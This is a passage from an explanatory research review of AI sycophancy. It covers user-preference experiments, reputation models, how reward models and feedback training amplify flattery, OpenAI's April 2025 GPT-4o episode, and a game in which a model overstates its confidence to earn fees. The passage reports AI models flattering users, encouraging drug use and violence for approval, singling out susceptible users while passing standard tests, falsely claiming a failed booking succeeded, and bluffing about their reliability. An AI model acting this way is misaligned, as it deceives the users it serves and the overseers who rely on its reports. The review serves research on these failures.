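Conlon and Schwardmann could detect much smaller ones because they collected about 10,000 conversations. Each participant completed ten of the 30 economic tasks, some alone, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a chatbot given an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The instruction raised the chatbot's bias towards arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 29 percentage points to 59.

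Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, compared with an average of 65%. The researchers carried out this choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave people some reason to answer truthfully. The drop in demand is only marginally significant, so the safest conclusion is that doubling the slant did not increase demand. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised demand by about 5 percentage points.

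Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less slanted than the more sycophantic one. Slant has shown no significant trend since 2024. The researchers suggest that companies may already be giving users about as much agreement as they want.

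People do choose agreement over neutrality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

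| Study | Subject | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal quarrels | Condemns the user | About as approving as commercial chatbots | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Neutral or challenging | Affirms the user's views | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Policies and emails | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary | More agreeable |
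| Naveed and Fain | Policies and emails | Ordinary | Agrees even against the facts | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary | Encourages the user's leaning | Less agreeable, slightly |
| Carro | Factual questions | Ordinary | Agrees with the user's guess | Less agreeable |

The findings on demand are therefore less contradictory than they look. People prefer an agreeable chatbot to a neutral or disapproving one, but they don't prefer one that is more agreeable than usual. The studies that make these different comparisons also cover different subjects, so people may instead want agreement about their personal lives and information about everything else. But Naveed and Fain kept the tasks the same and still found that ratings stopped rising once the chatbot was as agreeable as usual, so the comparison must explain at least part of the pattern. None of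 these studies compares an ordinary chatbot with a more agreeable one for personal advice, where people might still prefer the more agreeable one.

The low ratings of the accuracy-first version fit Holmström's model well. Users who expect the usual amount of slant and subtract it will underrate a system that leaves it out. But the model also predicts that adding extra slant raises a system's reputation as much as removing the same amount lowers it, and the experiments don't show this.

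A small change to the model would fix the problem. In the extended equation, s measures how much one more unit of slant improves the look of an answer, and it is constant. If s instead starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 at a slant of 2, the values used earlier give a slant of 0.88 in the first answer instead of 1.56. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the slant only to 1.29, instead of 3.65. Concern for the future would still produce flattery, but even a very patient system would stop before the slant reached 2, where adding more no longer improves the look of an answer.

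### Do people subtract the flattery they expect?

The strongest evidence that people adjust for flattery is the effect of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots on decisions. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions on the same task were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though it mostly gave people arguments for what they already favoured. The chatbot also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

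The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task, which asked people how much they would pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant widening. The more sycophantic chatbot had twice the usual slant, which affected decisions but only enough to keep the gap about as wide as it was without any chatbot.

In a survey of 249 experts, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by at least as much as it did. But they had just been asked how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them think more about the danger than about the value of the advice.

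Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model in which users know roughly how sycophantic chatbots are. Suppose one saver plans to put $700 of $1,000 into a stock fund, and another plans to put in $300. The chatbot's evidence points to $500, but it slants each answer by $50, so it recommends $550 to the first and $450 to the second. If both savers expect this slant, they subtract it and work back to $500. If they give the chatbot's evidence a weight of one fifth, they end up choosing $660 and $340, and the gap between them shrinks from $400 to $320. In general:

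change in the gap = w × (2 × unexpected slant − initial gap)

Here w is the weight users give to the chatbot's evidence. Slant that users expect drops out of the formula, as it does from the estimate of quality in Holmström's model. If the chatbot slanted by $150 and users still expected $50, the gap would shrink only to $360. This matches the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot.

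But people who don't correct for the slant would also converge. If the two savers take $550 and $450 at face value, they choose $670 and $330, and the gap shrinks to $340. A mildly sycophantic answer is still less extreme than the user's own opinion, so it pulls her towards the middle even if she suspects nothing. Naive users would move apart only if the slant exceeded $200, so that the AI recommended more than $700 to the first saver and less than $300 to the second. Convergence therefore shows that the advice was informative enough to outweigh its slant, but it doesn't show that people corrected for the slant.

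People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often (p = 0.02), which is better evidence of correction. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that less frequent users underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. But the more frequent users also found the conversations more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations, so they may instead have converged more because they gave the advice more weight. A direct test would ask participants to guess what the chatbot would have told someone who leaned the other way, and compare their guesses with what it actually told such people.

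Even people who pass that test might not make the correction that Holmström's model requires. Conlon and Schwardmann's users correct the advice before acting on it, while Holmström's evaluator corrects her opinion of the adviser. A user could discount a chatbot's encouragement and still think better of the chatbot for giving it.

### Mistaking accuracy for honesty

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) directly tested how people judge an adviser who may be protecting a reputation. The laboratory experiment had 94 participants and did not involve AI. It follows Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory of an expert who doesn't know his own ability and wants to look well informed.

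In each round, a reporter sees the coloured shell of a ball and reports on the colour of its hidden core. The ball is equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always match, or an uninformative one, where their colours are unrelated. Neither the reporter nor the evaluator knows which urn it came from. The evaluator hears the report, sees the core and estimates the chance that the urn was informative. The reporter earns more if this estimate is higher. Cores are either blue or orange, with blue making up 60% in some rounds and 80% in others. A reporter who sees a blue shell must say blue, but one who sees an orange shell may say either.

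Reporters are tempted to say blue because most cores are blue. After seeing an orange shell, a reporter should put the chance of a blue core at 33% if 60% of cores are blue, and at 57% if 80% are. In theory, everyone could be honest in the first case, but nobody would be in the second. Experienced reporters actually planned to be honest 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the theory allows. About 30% of reporters were mostly honest in both cases, and the researchers suggest that some people dislike lying.

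When a reporter said blue and the core was orange, evaluators underestimated the chance that the urn was informative, especially when 80% of cores were blue. If reporters were always honest, a wrong blue report would prove that the urn was uninformative. It proves much less if reporters often say blue whatever they see, because this one may have seen an orange shell and ignored it. Reporters ignored orange shells more often when 80% of cores were blue than when 60% were, so evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn higher in that case. Instead they put it lower, at 30% on average compared with 35%. The reporters' actual behaviour implied 44% and 40% respectively.

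Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave like this if they treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as dishonest. If 80% of cores are blue, someone who says blue every time is right 80% of the time and seems trustworthy. In that case, the median evaluator's judgements implied a belief that reporters were honest 65% of the time, nearly twice the true rate. When 60% of cores were blue, the implied belief was 50%, almost exactly the true rate.

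A chatbot that agrees with a well-informed user would benefit from the same mistake. Because she is usually right, the chatbot will be too, and she may credit it with honesty. She could discover its slant only through questions where she was wrong and later found out. In the experiment, however, the mistake also reduced the gain from conforming, because evaluators punished wrong blue reports more than they should have. When 80% of cores were blue, conforming still brought a larger gain than honesty.

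Trusting evaluators can also make reporters more honest. In a separate treatment, the researchers replaced the human evaluators with a computer program that treated every report as honest. When 60% of cores were blue, reporters planned to be honest about 66% of the time, compared with 49% with human evaluators. When 80% were blue, the switch made no difference because conforming was still the better choice for reporters.

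### Trust over weeks

In the theory, a reputation builds up over many answers, but most of these experiments are too short to show this. Cheng and colleagues' participants had at most one conversation, and Sun and Wang's chats lasted about six minutes on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants spent about an hour on ten tasks, but the chatbot kept changing. The experiment with coloured balls ran for 64 rounds, but the computer matched each evaluator with a random reporter every round, so evaluators learned about reporters in general rather than about one reporter's record.

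In a longer study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 participants spent three weeks either using no AI or talking every other day to a chatbot that was agreeable, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about personal matters such as relationships and habits. From the start, people with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the difference grew. They also consistently found the conversations more helpful, although ratings other than feeling understood stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks.

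Participants also rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the agreeable chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted for all three weeks.

If people gradually learned to see through flattery, the advantage should have shrunk. Three weeks may be too short for that, and personal advice rarely produces an error as clear as a wrong date. The chatbots also forgot each conversation once it ended. One that remembered its users might seem even more understanding, or might contradict itself more noticeably. For factual questions, Carro cites an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which confident wrong answers badly damaged trust, which recovered very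 slowly.

People may also return to an agreeable chatbot without believing that its advice is better. In a shorter experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the agreeable or the neutral chatbot. They rated the agreeable one higher for emotional support and validation, but ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. Holmström's evaluator eventually knows how good an adviser is, and another flattering answer then hardly affects her opinion. A user who comes back because she feels understood may value the next flattering answer as much as the first, so flattery could keep bringing her back long after she has made up her mind about the chatbot's competence.

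## Does training on feedback make a model act for its future standing?

Users' trust in an agreeable chatbot creates an incentive to flatter them only if someone who gains from that trust later can shape the chatbot's answers now. In Holmström's model, the manager controls his own work now and benefits from his reputation later. For a chatbot, the party in this position could be the model during training, a model version that the company keeps or withdraws, or the company itself.

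| Whose career | Evaluator | Payoff | Horizon | How trust changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model in training | Raters, through a reward model | The score of each answer | One answer or a short conversation | Not at all while the reward model stays the same |
| A model version | The company, which watches test users | Staying in service | The test, then the time until the next version | The company compares ratings and usage with the old version's |
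| The company | Users | Revenue from users who return | Years | Users learn from answers, other people and the news |

The company is the closest match to Holmström's manager, but it sets the slant only indirectly, by choosing what to reward in training and which version to release. Most of the evidence is about training, where sycophancy may also have a simpler cause.

### A reward for each answer

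A reward model scores only the answer just given. During training, a model's answer doesn't change which question it gets next or how the next answer is scored, so giving more weight to future rewards would make no difference. The gains in later standing that drive slant in Holmström's model are therefore zero here.

The model can still learn to flatter. If raters prefer agreement, the reward model will add a bonus, b, for each unit of slant. The condition for the best slant becomes

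b + discounted gains in later standing = g'(a)

where g(a) now stands for whatever holds slant back in training, such as a reward for accuracy or the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. If b is 0.5, g(a) is a²/2 and later standing doesn't count, the slant is 0.5 for every evaluator. If later standing also counted, with the values used for Holmström's model, the slant would be 2.06 in the first answer and 0.58 in the hundredth. Sycophancy alone is therefore no evidence of career concerns.

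### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers that paid raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, then used those features to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

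They then tested Claude 2's preference model, the reward model Anthropic had used to train it, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

During reinforcement learning against this preference model, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from a related model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

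More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement is weak on average and varies a lot between groups of raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared the winning and losing answers in three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's collection, the winner was the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

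Agreement is often the right response, so cases where the user is wrong are more informative. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the bonus for agreeing was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. If these figures are right, a company can change the size of the bonus, and even its sign, by choosing different raters.

A company can also reward agreement without using human raters. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on scores from an AI judge. They picked values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Telling the judge to emphasise these values rather than suppress them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect was small, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. But the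 judge would not later decide whether to use the model, so reputation can't explain the increase.

### How training enlarges a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training on a fixed reward model makes sycophancy worse. It assumes an ideal form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(pressure × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The pressure measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

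Let p be the share of answers in which the original model agrees with a user's false claim. Let M₁ be the average of e^(pressure × score) over those answers, and M₀ the average over answers that don't agree. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

p × M₁ / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

Agreement rises exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 while corrections score 0. Training raises agreement to 40% at a pressure of 1 and to 65% at a pressure of 2.

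Only the average scores matter when the pressure is weak, but a few very high scores can reverse the result when it is strong. Suppose corrections still score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the tenth is charming and scores 3. The average agreeing answer then scores −0.6. Agreement starts at 20% and falls to 19% at a pressure of 0.3, but at a pressure of 1 it rises to 37%, because training has made the charming answers much more common. A company that tested its model early in training could conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

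Turning raters' preferences into scores adds a similar complication. A standard reward model is trained so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where the agreeable answer is absurd, they prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters favour agreement in most comparisons, yet the average log odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

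To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. This supports the formula's main prediction, and may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects.

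The formula also implies that training changes little where the original model hardly ever agrees. If it agrees 1% of the time instead of 20%, a pressure of 1 raises that only to 2.7%. Real training seems to spread the habit further. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 openly available models at different stages of training. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The ideal formula treats each question separately, but a real network probably learns a general habit of giving in.

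Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the first example, the penalty is 1 point, which brings agreement back to 20% but leaves the original model's sycophancy unchanged. They conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they may share its mistake. The large gap on Chatbot Arena fits this, since voters there judge answers to their own questions, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

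### What changes when the company collects new ratings

A fixed reward model is like the naive evaluator in Holmström's model, who never learns to expect flattery. Human raters could learn to expect it, but this helps less when they compare two answers from the same model, as they usually do. A rater who subtracts the same expected slant from both answers will still make the same choice.

Companies can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model. Suppose raters have grown tired of flattery, and the bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the penalty stays the same, the next version's slant also falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The evaluator's opinion has changed in response to earlier answers, as in Holmström's model. But training never rewarded or penalised the first version for changing that opinion, so it gave that version no incentive to act for its future standing.

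The bonus could also grow. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) warn that periodic retraining may not correct an AI system's bad influence on what people want, because the people who give the new ratings may already have changed. Raters who had come to like flattery would reward it more, and retraining would then increase it.

Some methods update the reward model while the AI is still learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes one such method, Cooper, which uses rule-based checks to find correct answers and keeps adjusting the reward model to stop the AI from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. These adjustments make the evaluator better at judging answers rather than more or less trusting of the AI.

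### Training on users' reactions

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings resemble a reputation more than paid raters' comparisons do, because users decide whether to come back. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such ratings over several rounds, using other language models to simulate the users.

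When users gave positive ratings to answers that supported their harmful wishes, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and violence. When only 2% of users would rate such answers positively, it learned to recognise them and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests then showed no difference between this model and the original.

All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns, with no future business at stake. In one setting, though, the model did learn to act to win later approval. A user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. This was not a career concern, because users gave higher ratings when they were in a better mood, not because they thought the AI was more capable.

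In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to say that it had booked the ticket. This worked because the conversation ended before the user could find out. A longer horizon can reduce dishonesty, because a model that had to deal with the same user after they found out would have had a reason to admit the failure.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of patience.

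### Versions that users come back to

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings rewarded agreement directly, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

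User feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI first tested the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use. The results were good, and the company released the model even though some expert testers had said it "felt" slightly off. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, a version called HH had won these tests because people returned to it more often, and the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected that it was too sycophantic.

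If that account is right, HH had something like a career, in that it was released because it brought users back. Neither the model nor its training had to aim at this. Selection alone can favour behaviour whose benefits come later, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed with much simpler systems.

In their clearest experiment, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner's discount factor to 0, so it should ignore the later gain and never cooperate. With a basic learning algorithm, it almost never did. But when they trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many learned to cooperate. Each learner's own training still ignored the future,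 but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the researchers selected which to copy.

They also simulated a news recommender whose users became more or less loyal depending on how much its top article interested them. With selection, the recommender's predictions improved faster, and it caused larger changes in its users' interests and in the mix of users. These were small simulated systems rather than language models, and loyalty depended on users' interests rather than their opinion of the recommender's quality.

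Selection between chatbot versions is probably a much weaker force than training. Choosing between two versions provides at most one bit of information, while training can draw on a very large number of ratings. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, although it tested many smaller adjustments separately. Selection also wouldn't necessarily produce the pattern Holmström's model predicts, because a version that flattered everyone equally could win a test of return rates as easily as one that flattered mainly new users.

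Since the episode, OpenAI has said that it will test for sycophancy before release. When GPT-5 came out later in 2025, VentureBeat reported that the company had cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%. A single rate can't show whether the drop came from a smaller direct reward or a weaker concern for reputation. To distinguish the two, a company would have to report separate rates for new and long-standing users, or for one-off questions and continuing conversations.

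### Does a longer horizon help?

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation assumes that a more patient company flatters less, the opposite of what Holmström's model predicts.

Both can be true, depending on what happens to users' trust after the first good impression. In Holmström's model, flattery never harms the AI's standing. Suppose instead that one unit of slant toward a user's opinion raises her reliance by 0.5 in the next period, then lowers it by 0.2 in each of the four periods after that, as she discovers errors. The discounted total is 0.16 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the company flatters a little. With a factor of 0.9 the total falls to −0.11, and the company prefers to slant slightly away from the user's opinion.

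Carroll and colleagues describe the same trade-off for AI systems that influence people. A recommender optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, while a longer horizon leads it to avoid clickbait because it erodes trust. But a longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, so changing the horizon can't remove every bad incentive. In their example, showing a man conspiracy theories loses the system 100 points at first, because he dislikes them. Once they have won him over, each further one earns 100 points, so the strategy produces a net gain from the third step.

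Recommender systems already have objectives of this kind. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommending Pinterest posts, defines the ideal reward as 1 whenever a user returns within a set time and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor for later periods. A chatbot trained on this reward would have the future payoff that ordinary training lacks.

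In work closer to language models, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different delays, instead of a single positive or negative reaction. This makes it possible to reward some later behaviours and penalise others.

Even a reward for returning users would not be enough to show career concerns, since people may also return out of habit or because they feel understood.

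### An experiment that would tell them apart

No published experiment on language models appears to have varied the horizon, the evaluator's certainty and the noise in her ratings separately during training. Researchers could do so with a simulated evaluator that follows Holmström's formulas.

In each round, the evaluator would ask a question and state her opinion. The program would compute how good the answer looks to her from its accuracy, a fixed bonus for agreement and random noise, then update her estimate of the model's quality. The model's reward in each round would be the estimate she held before that round's answer, minus a penalty for slant. Pleasing her could therefore increase the model's reward only in later rounds, by raising her estimate.

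A second group of models would receive an immediate reward for agreeing with the evaluator, with no effect on later rounds. In both groups, slant would be how far a model's answer moves when the model learns the evaluator's opinion.

With the values used earlier and an immediate bonus of 0.5, the two explanations make these predictions for the first answer:

| What the experimenter changes | Slant if only later standing counts | Slant if only immediate agreement counts |
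| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of another question: 0, 50% or 90% | 0, 0.39 or 1.56 | 0.5 throughout |
| Evaluator's initial precision: 1 or 10 | 1.56 or 0.53 | 0.5 in both cases |
| Noise that the evaluator knows about: normal or double | 1.56 or 0.90 | 0.5 in both cases |
| Noise that she doesn't know about: normal or double | 1.56 in both cases | 0.5 in both cases |

The number of questions in a conversation should be random. If it is fixed, the evaluator becomes more certain as the end approaches, so a fall in slant could be caused by either the evaluator's certainty or the approaching end. If there is always a 90% chance of another question, the expected number of remaining questions stays the same, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The model also needs to know this chance and how many answers the evaluator has already seen, or it can't adjust its slant to them.

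Noise needs the most care, because it can also weaken a direct reward. If raters choose the agreeable answer 73% of the time, a standard reward model scores it about 1 point higher. If half of their choices become random, they choose it only about 62% of the time, and its advantage falls to less than half a point. The researchers should therefore set the immediate bonus by hand instead of learning it from noisy comparisons. They should also train every group for long enough, because noise slows learning.

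Training over many rounds may be unstable, as it was for Williams and colleagues, but the experiment doesn't need very long conversations. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten rounds account for 87% of the predicted slant in the first answer. The models whose training doesn't count future rewards also need checking. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, one standard algorithm with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating in three of five runs, even without selection, because its past and present choices were so similar that it credited the current choice with the benefits of the previous one.

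After training, researchers could tell each model that the evaluator will not return. A model that had learned to flatter for the sake of later rounds should then stop flattering. Prompting an existing chatbot in the same way would be easier, but the result would depend on whatever it had already learned about reputation from human writing. With models trained for the experiment, researchers would know what the training had rewarded.

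## Do language models manage their reputation as the theory predicts?

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) takes the easier route of prompting an existing model. It works out how an agent that cares only about its income should report its confidence, then puts a language model in the agent's place. The experiment tests whether a model manages its reputation, which it would have to do if it flattered users for the sake of reputation. It doesn't test flattery itself, because the reports concern the agent's own reliability rather than the user's opinions.

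### Reporting confidence for a fee

The game has two rounds. In each, a user has a task worth 1 to her once complete. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort equivalent to 0.5, or she can pay an AI agent 0.1 to try. The agent succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time. Only the agent knows which kind it faces, and it tells her its confidence is either high or low. She should therefore delegate if the chance of success is above 60%.

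She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. She revises both beliefs by Bayes' rule, but she sees whether the agent would have succeeded only if she delegates. A low report therefore lets the agent avoid a test, much as a bad review does for the film critic in Camara and Dupuis's example. Unlike the critic, the agent gives up its fee by avoiding the test, because it is paid only when she delegates.

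Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the evaluator believes that even strategic agents tell the truth, she takes a high report to mean that the task is easy. She then attributes any failure to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, so the failure changes neither of her beliefs. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing if the task fails. Every strategic agent would do this, so her belief that they tell the truth would be wrong.

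How much risk a strategic agent should take in the first round depends on how much a failure would damage its reputation. Suppose the evaluator thinks the agent is 50% likely to be honest and 50% likely to be able, and expects strategic agents to claim high confidence every time. If the agent claims high confidence and succeeds, her belief in its ability rises to 75% and her belief in its honesty falls to 46%. If it fails, her belief in its ability falls to 36% and her belief in its honesty to 13%, and she won't delegate to it again. The paper calls such a reputation fragile.

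An agent's reputation is robust if the evaluator would delegate to it again even after a failure. If she starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest, a failure lowers that belief to 57%, which is still high enough for her to delegate again. The same failure raises her belief that the agent is able from 50% to 58%, because able agents more often have reason to be confident.

An agent's reputation is exposed if the evaluator would stop delegating to it even after a success. For example, this happens when she is 85% sure that the agent is honest but thinks it is almost certainly less able. Less able honest agents seldom claim high confidence, so such a claim makes her doubt the agent's honesty.

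Let δ be the weight the agent gives to the current round, which leaves 1 − δ for the next. With a robust reputation, it should claim high confidence on every task whatever δ is. With a fragile one, a bluff on a hard task earns δ × 0.1 now. But it fails 85% of the time and then costs (1 − δ) × 0.1 in the next round, which a low report would have secured by proving the agent honest. Bluffing on every hard task therefore pays if

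δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means a δ above 0.46. Below that threshold, the agent should bluff on some hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to reading failures as bad luck. If both of her beliefs are at 50%, the equilibrium rate is about 65% of hard tasks. With an exposed reputation, the agent should bluff every time only if δ is above 0.5.

Patience works differently here than in Holmström's model, where a manager who cared only about today would make no effort to impress anyone. In this game, today's fee tempts the agent to exaggerate, and concern for its reputation holds it back because the user finds out when a task fails.

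The agent may also hide its confidence on easy tasks. But in equilibrium this happens only if the user treats a low report as stronger evidence of an easy task than a high one, which requires the user to believe that most agents are strategic.

### What the model did

The experiment used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. The prompt gave the model the rules, the user's two beliefs, the value of δ and the model's true chance of success. It also described the model as able and strategic and stated that its report need not match the truth. Before choosing, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each report in this round and the next. The researchers combined 25 pairs of beliefs with four values of δ to make 100 states, and in each state they asked 20 times about an easy task and 20 times about a hard one.

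The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, despite having just read in the prompt that it would probably fail. It did so at least half the time in 75 of the 100 states. On easy tasks, it correctly reported high confidence 98% of the time.

The table gives the share of hard tasks on which it bluffed, with the theory's prediction in brackets. None of the 25 pairs of beliefs fell in the exposed region.

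| Reputation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| Fragile | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too poor for any report to matter | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

With a fragile reputation, the model behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Its bluffing rate stayed level while δ was below the threshold and rose by 12 points once δ passed it. But the rate also rose by 16 points with a robust reputation, where the theory predicts no change. At a δ of 0.65, the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task in both cases, but the model bluffed on 71.6%.

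The model's stated payoffs help to explain this. In states where the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its reputation was robust, it expected only 44% of the next round's fee, though it was certain to receive all of it. Putting these next-round expectations into the theory's formula gives a jump of 17 points for robust reputations, close to the measured 16. When the model's stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. It therefore weighed the current fee against the next one, as the theory says it should, but underestimated its own reputation.

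For fragile reputations, the language model matches the theory less closely than the averages suggest. Below the threshold, the predicted rate varies from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. Only one of the four values of δ lay above the threshold, so the jump could have come at any δ between 0.45 and 0.65. The model also bluffed on 38% to 53% of hard tasks in states where, in equilibrium, nothing it said could earn it a fee, so it seems to bluff more from habit than from calculation.

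The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Across five versions, the model bluffed on between 56% and 86% of hard tasks. Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.65 increased bluffing by 15 points in the main version, but by only 1 point in a version that instead asked the model to predict what the user would do. The theory's most distinctive prediction is a larger jump for fragile reputations than for robust ones, and no version clearly showed this. Asking the model to work out its payoffs in both rounds may have created some of the strategic reasoning that the experiment measured.

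### Real questions and the cost to users

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues had the model judge its own chance of success on multiple-choice mathematics questions. They gave it the questions once on their own and once inside the game, where it could report any confidence from 0 to 100%.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
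| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Right answers when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19. But almost two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher confidence, and the researchers couldn't establish why the answers got worse. The third row is stronger evidence of distortion. In the game, the model's confidence was only half as informative about whether it was right, partly because 56% of its reports were exactly 100%.

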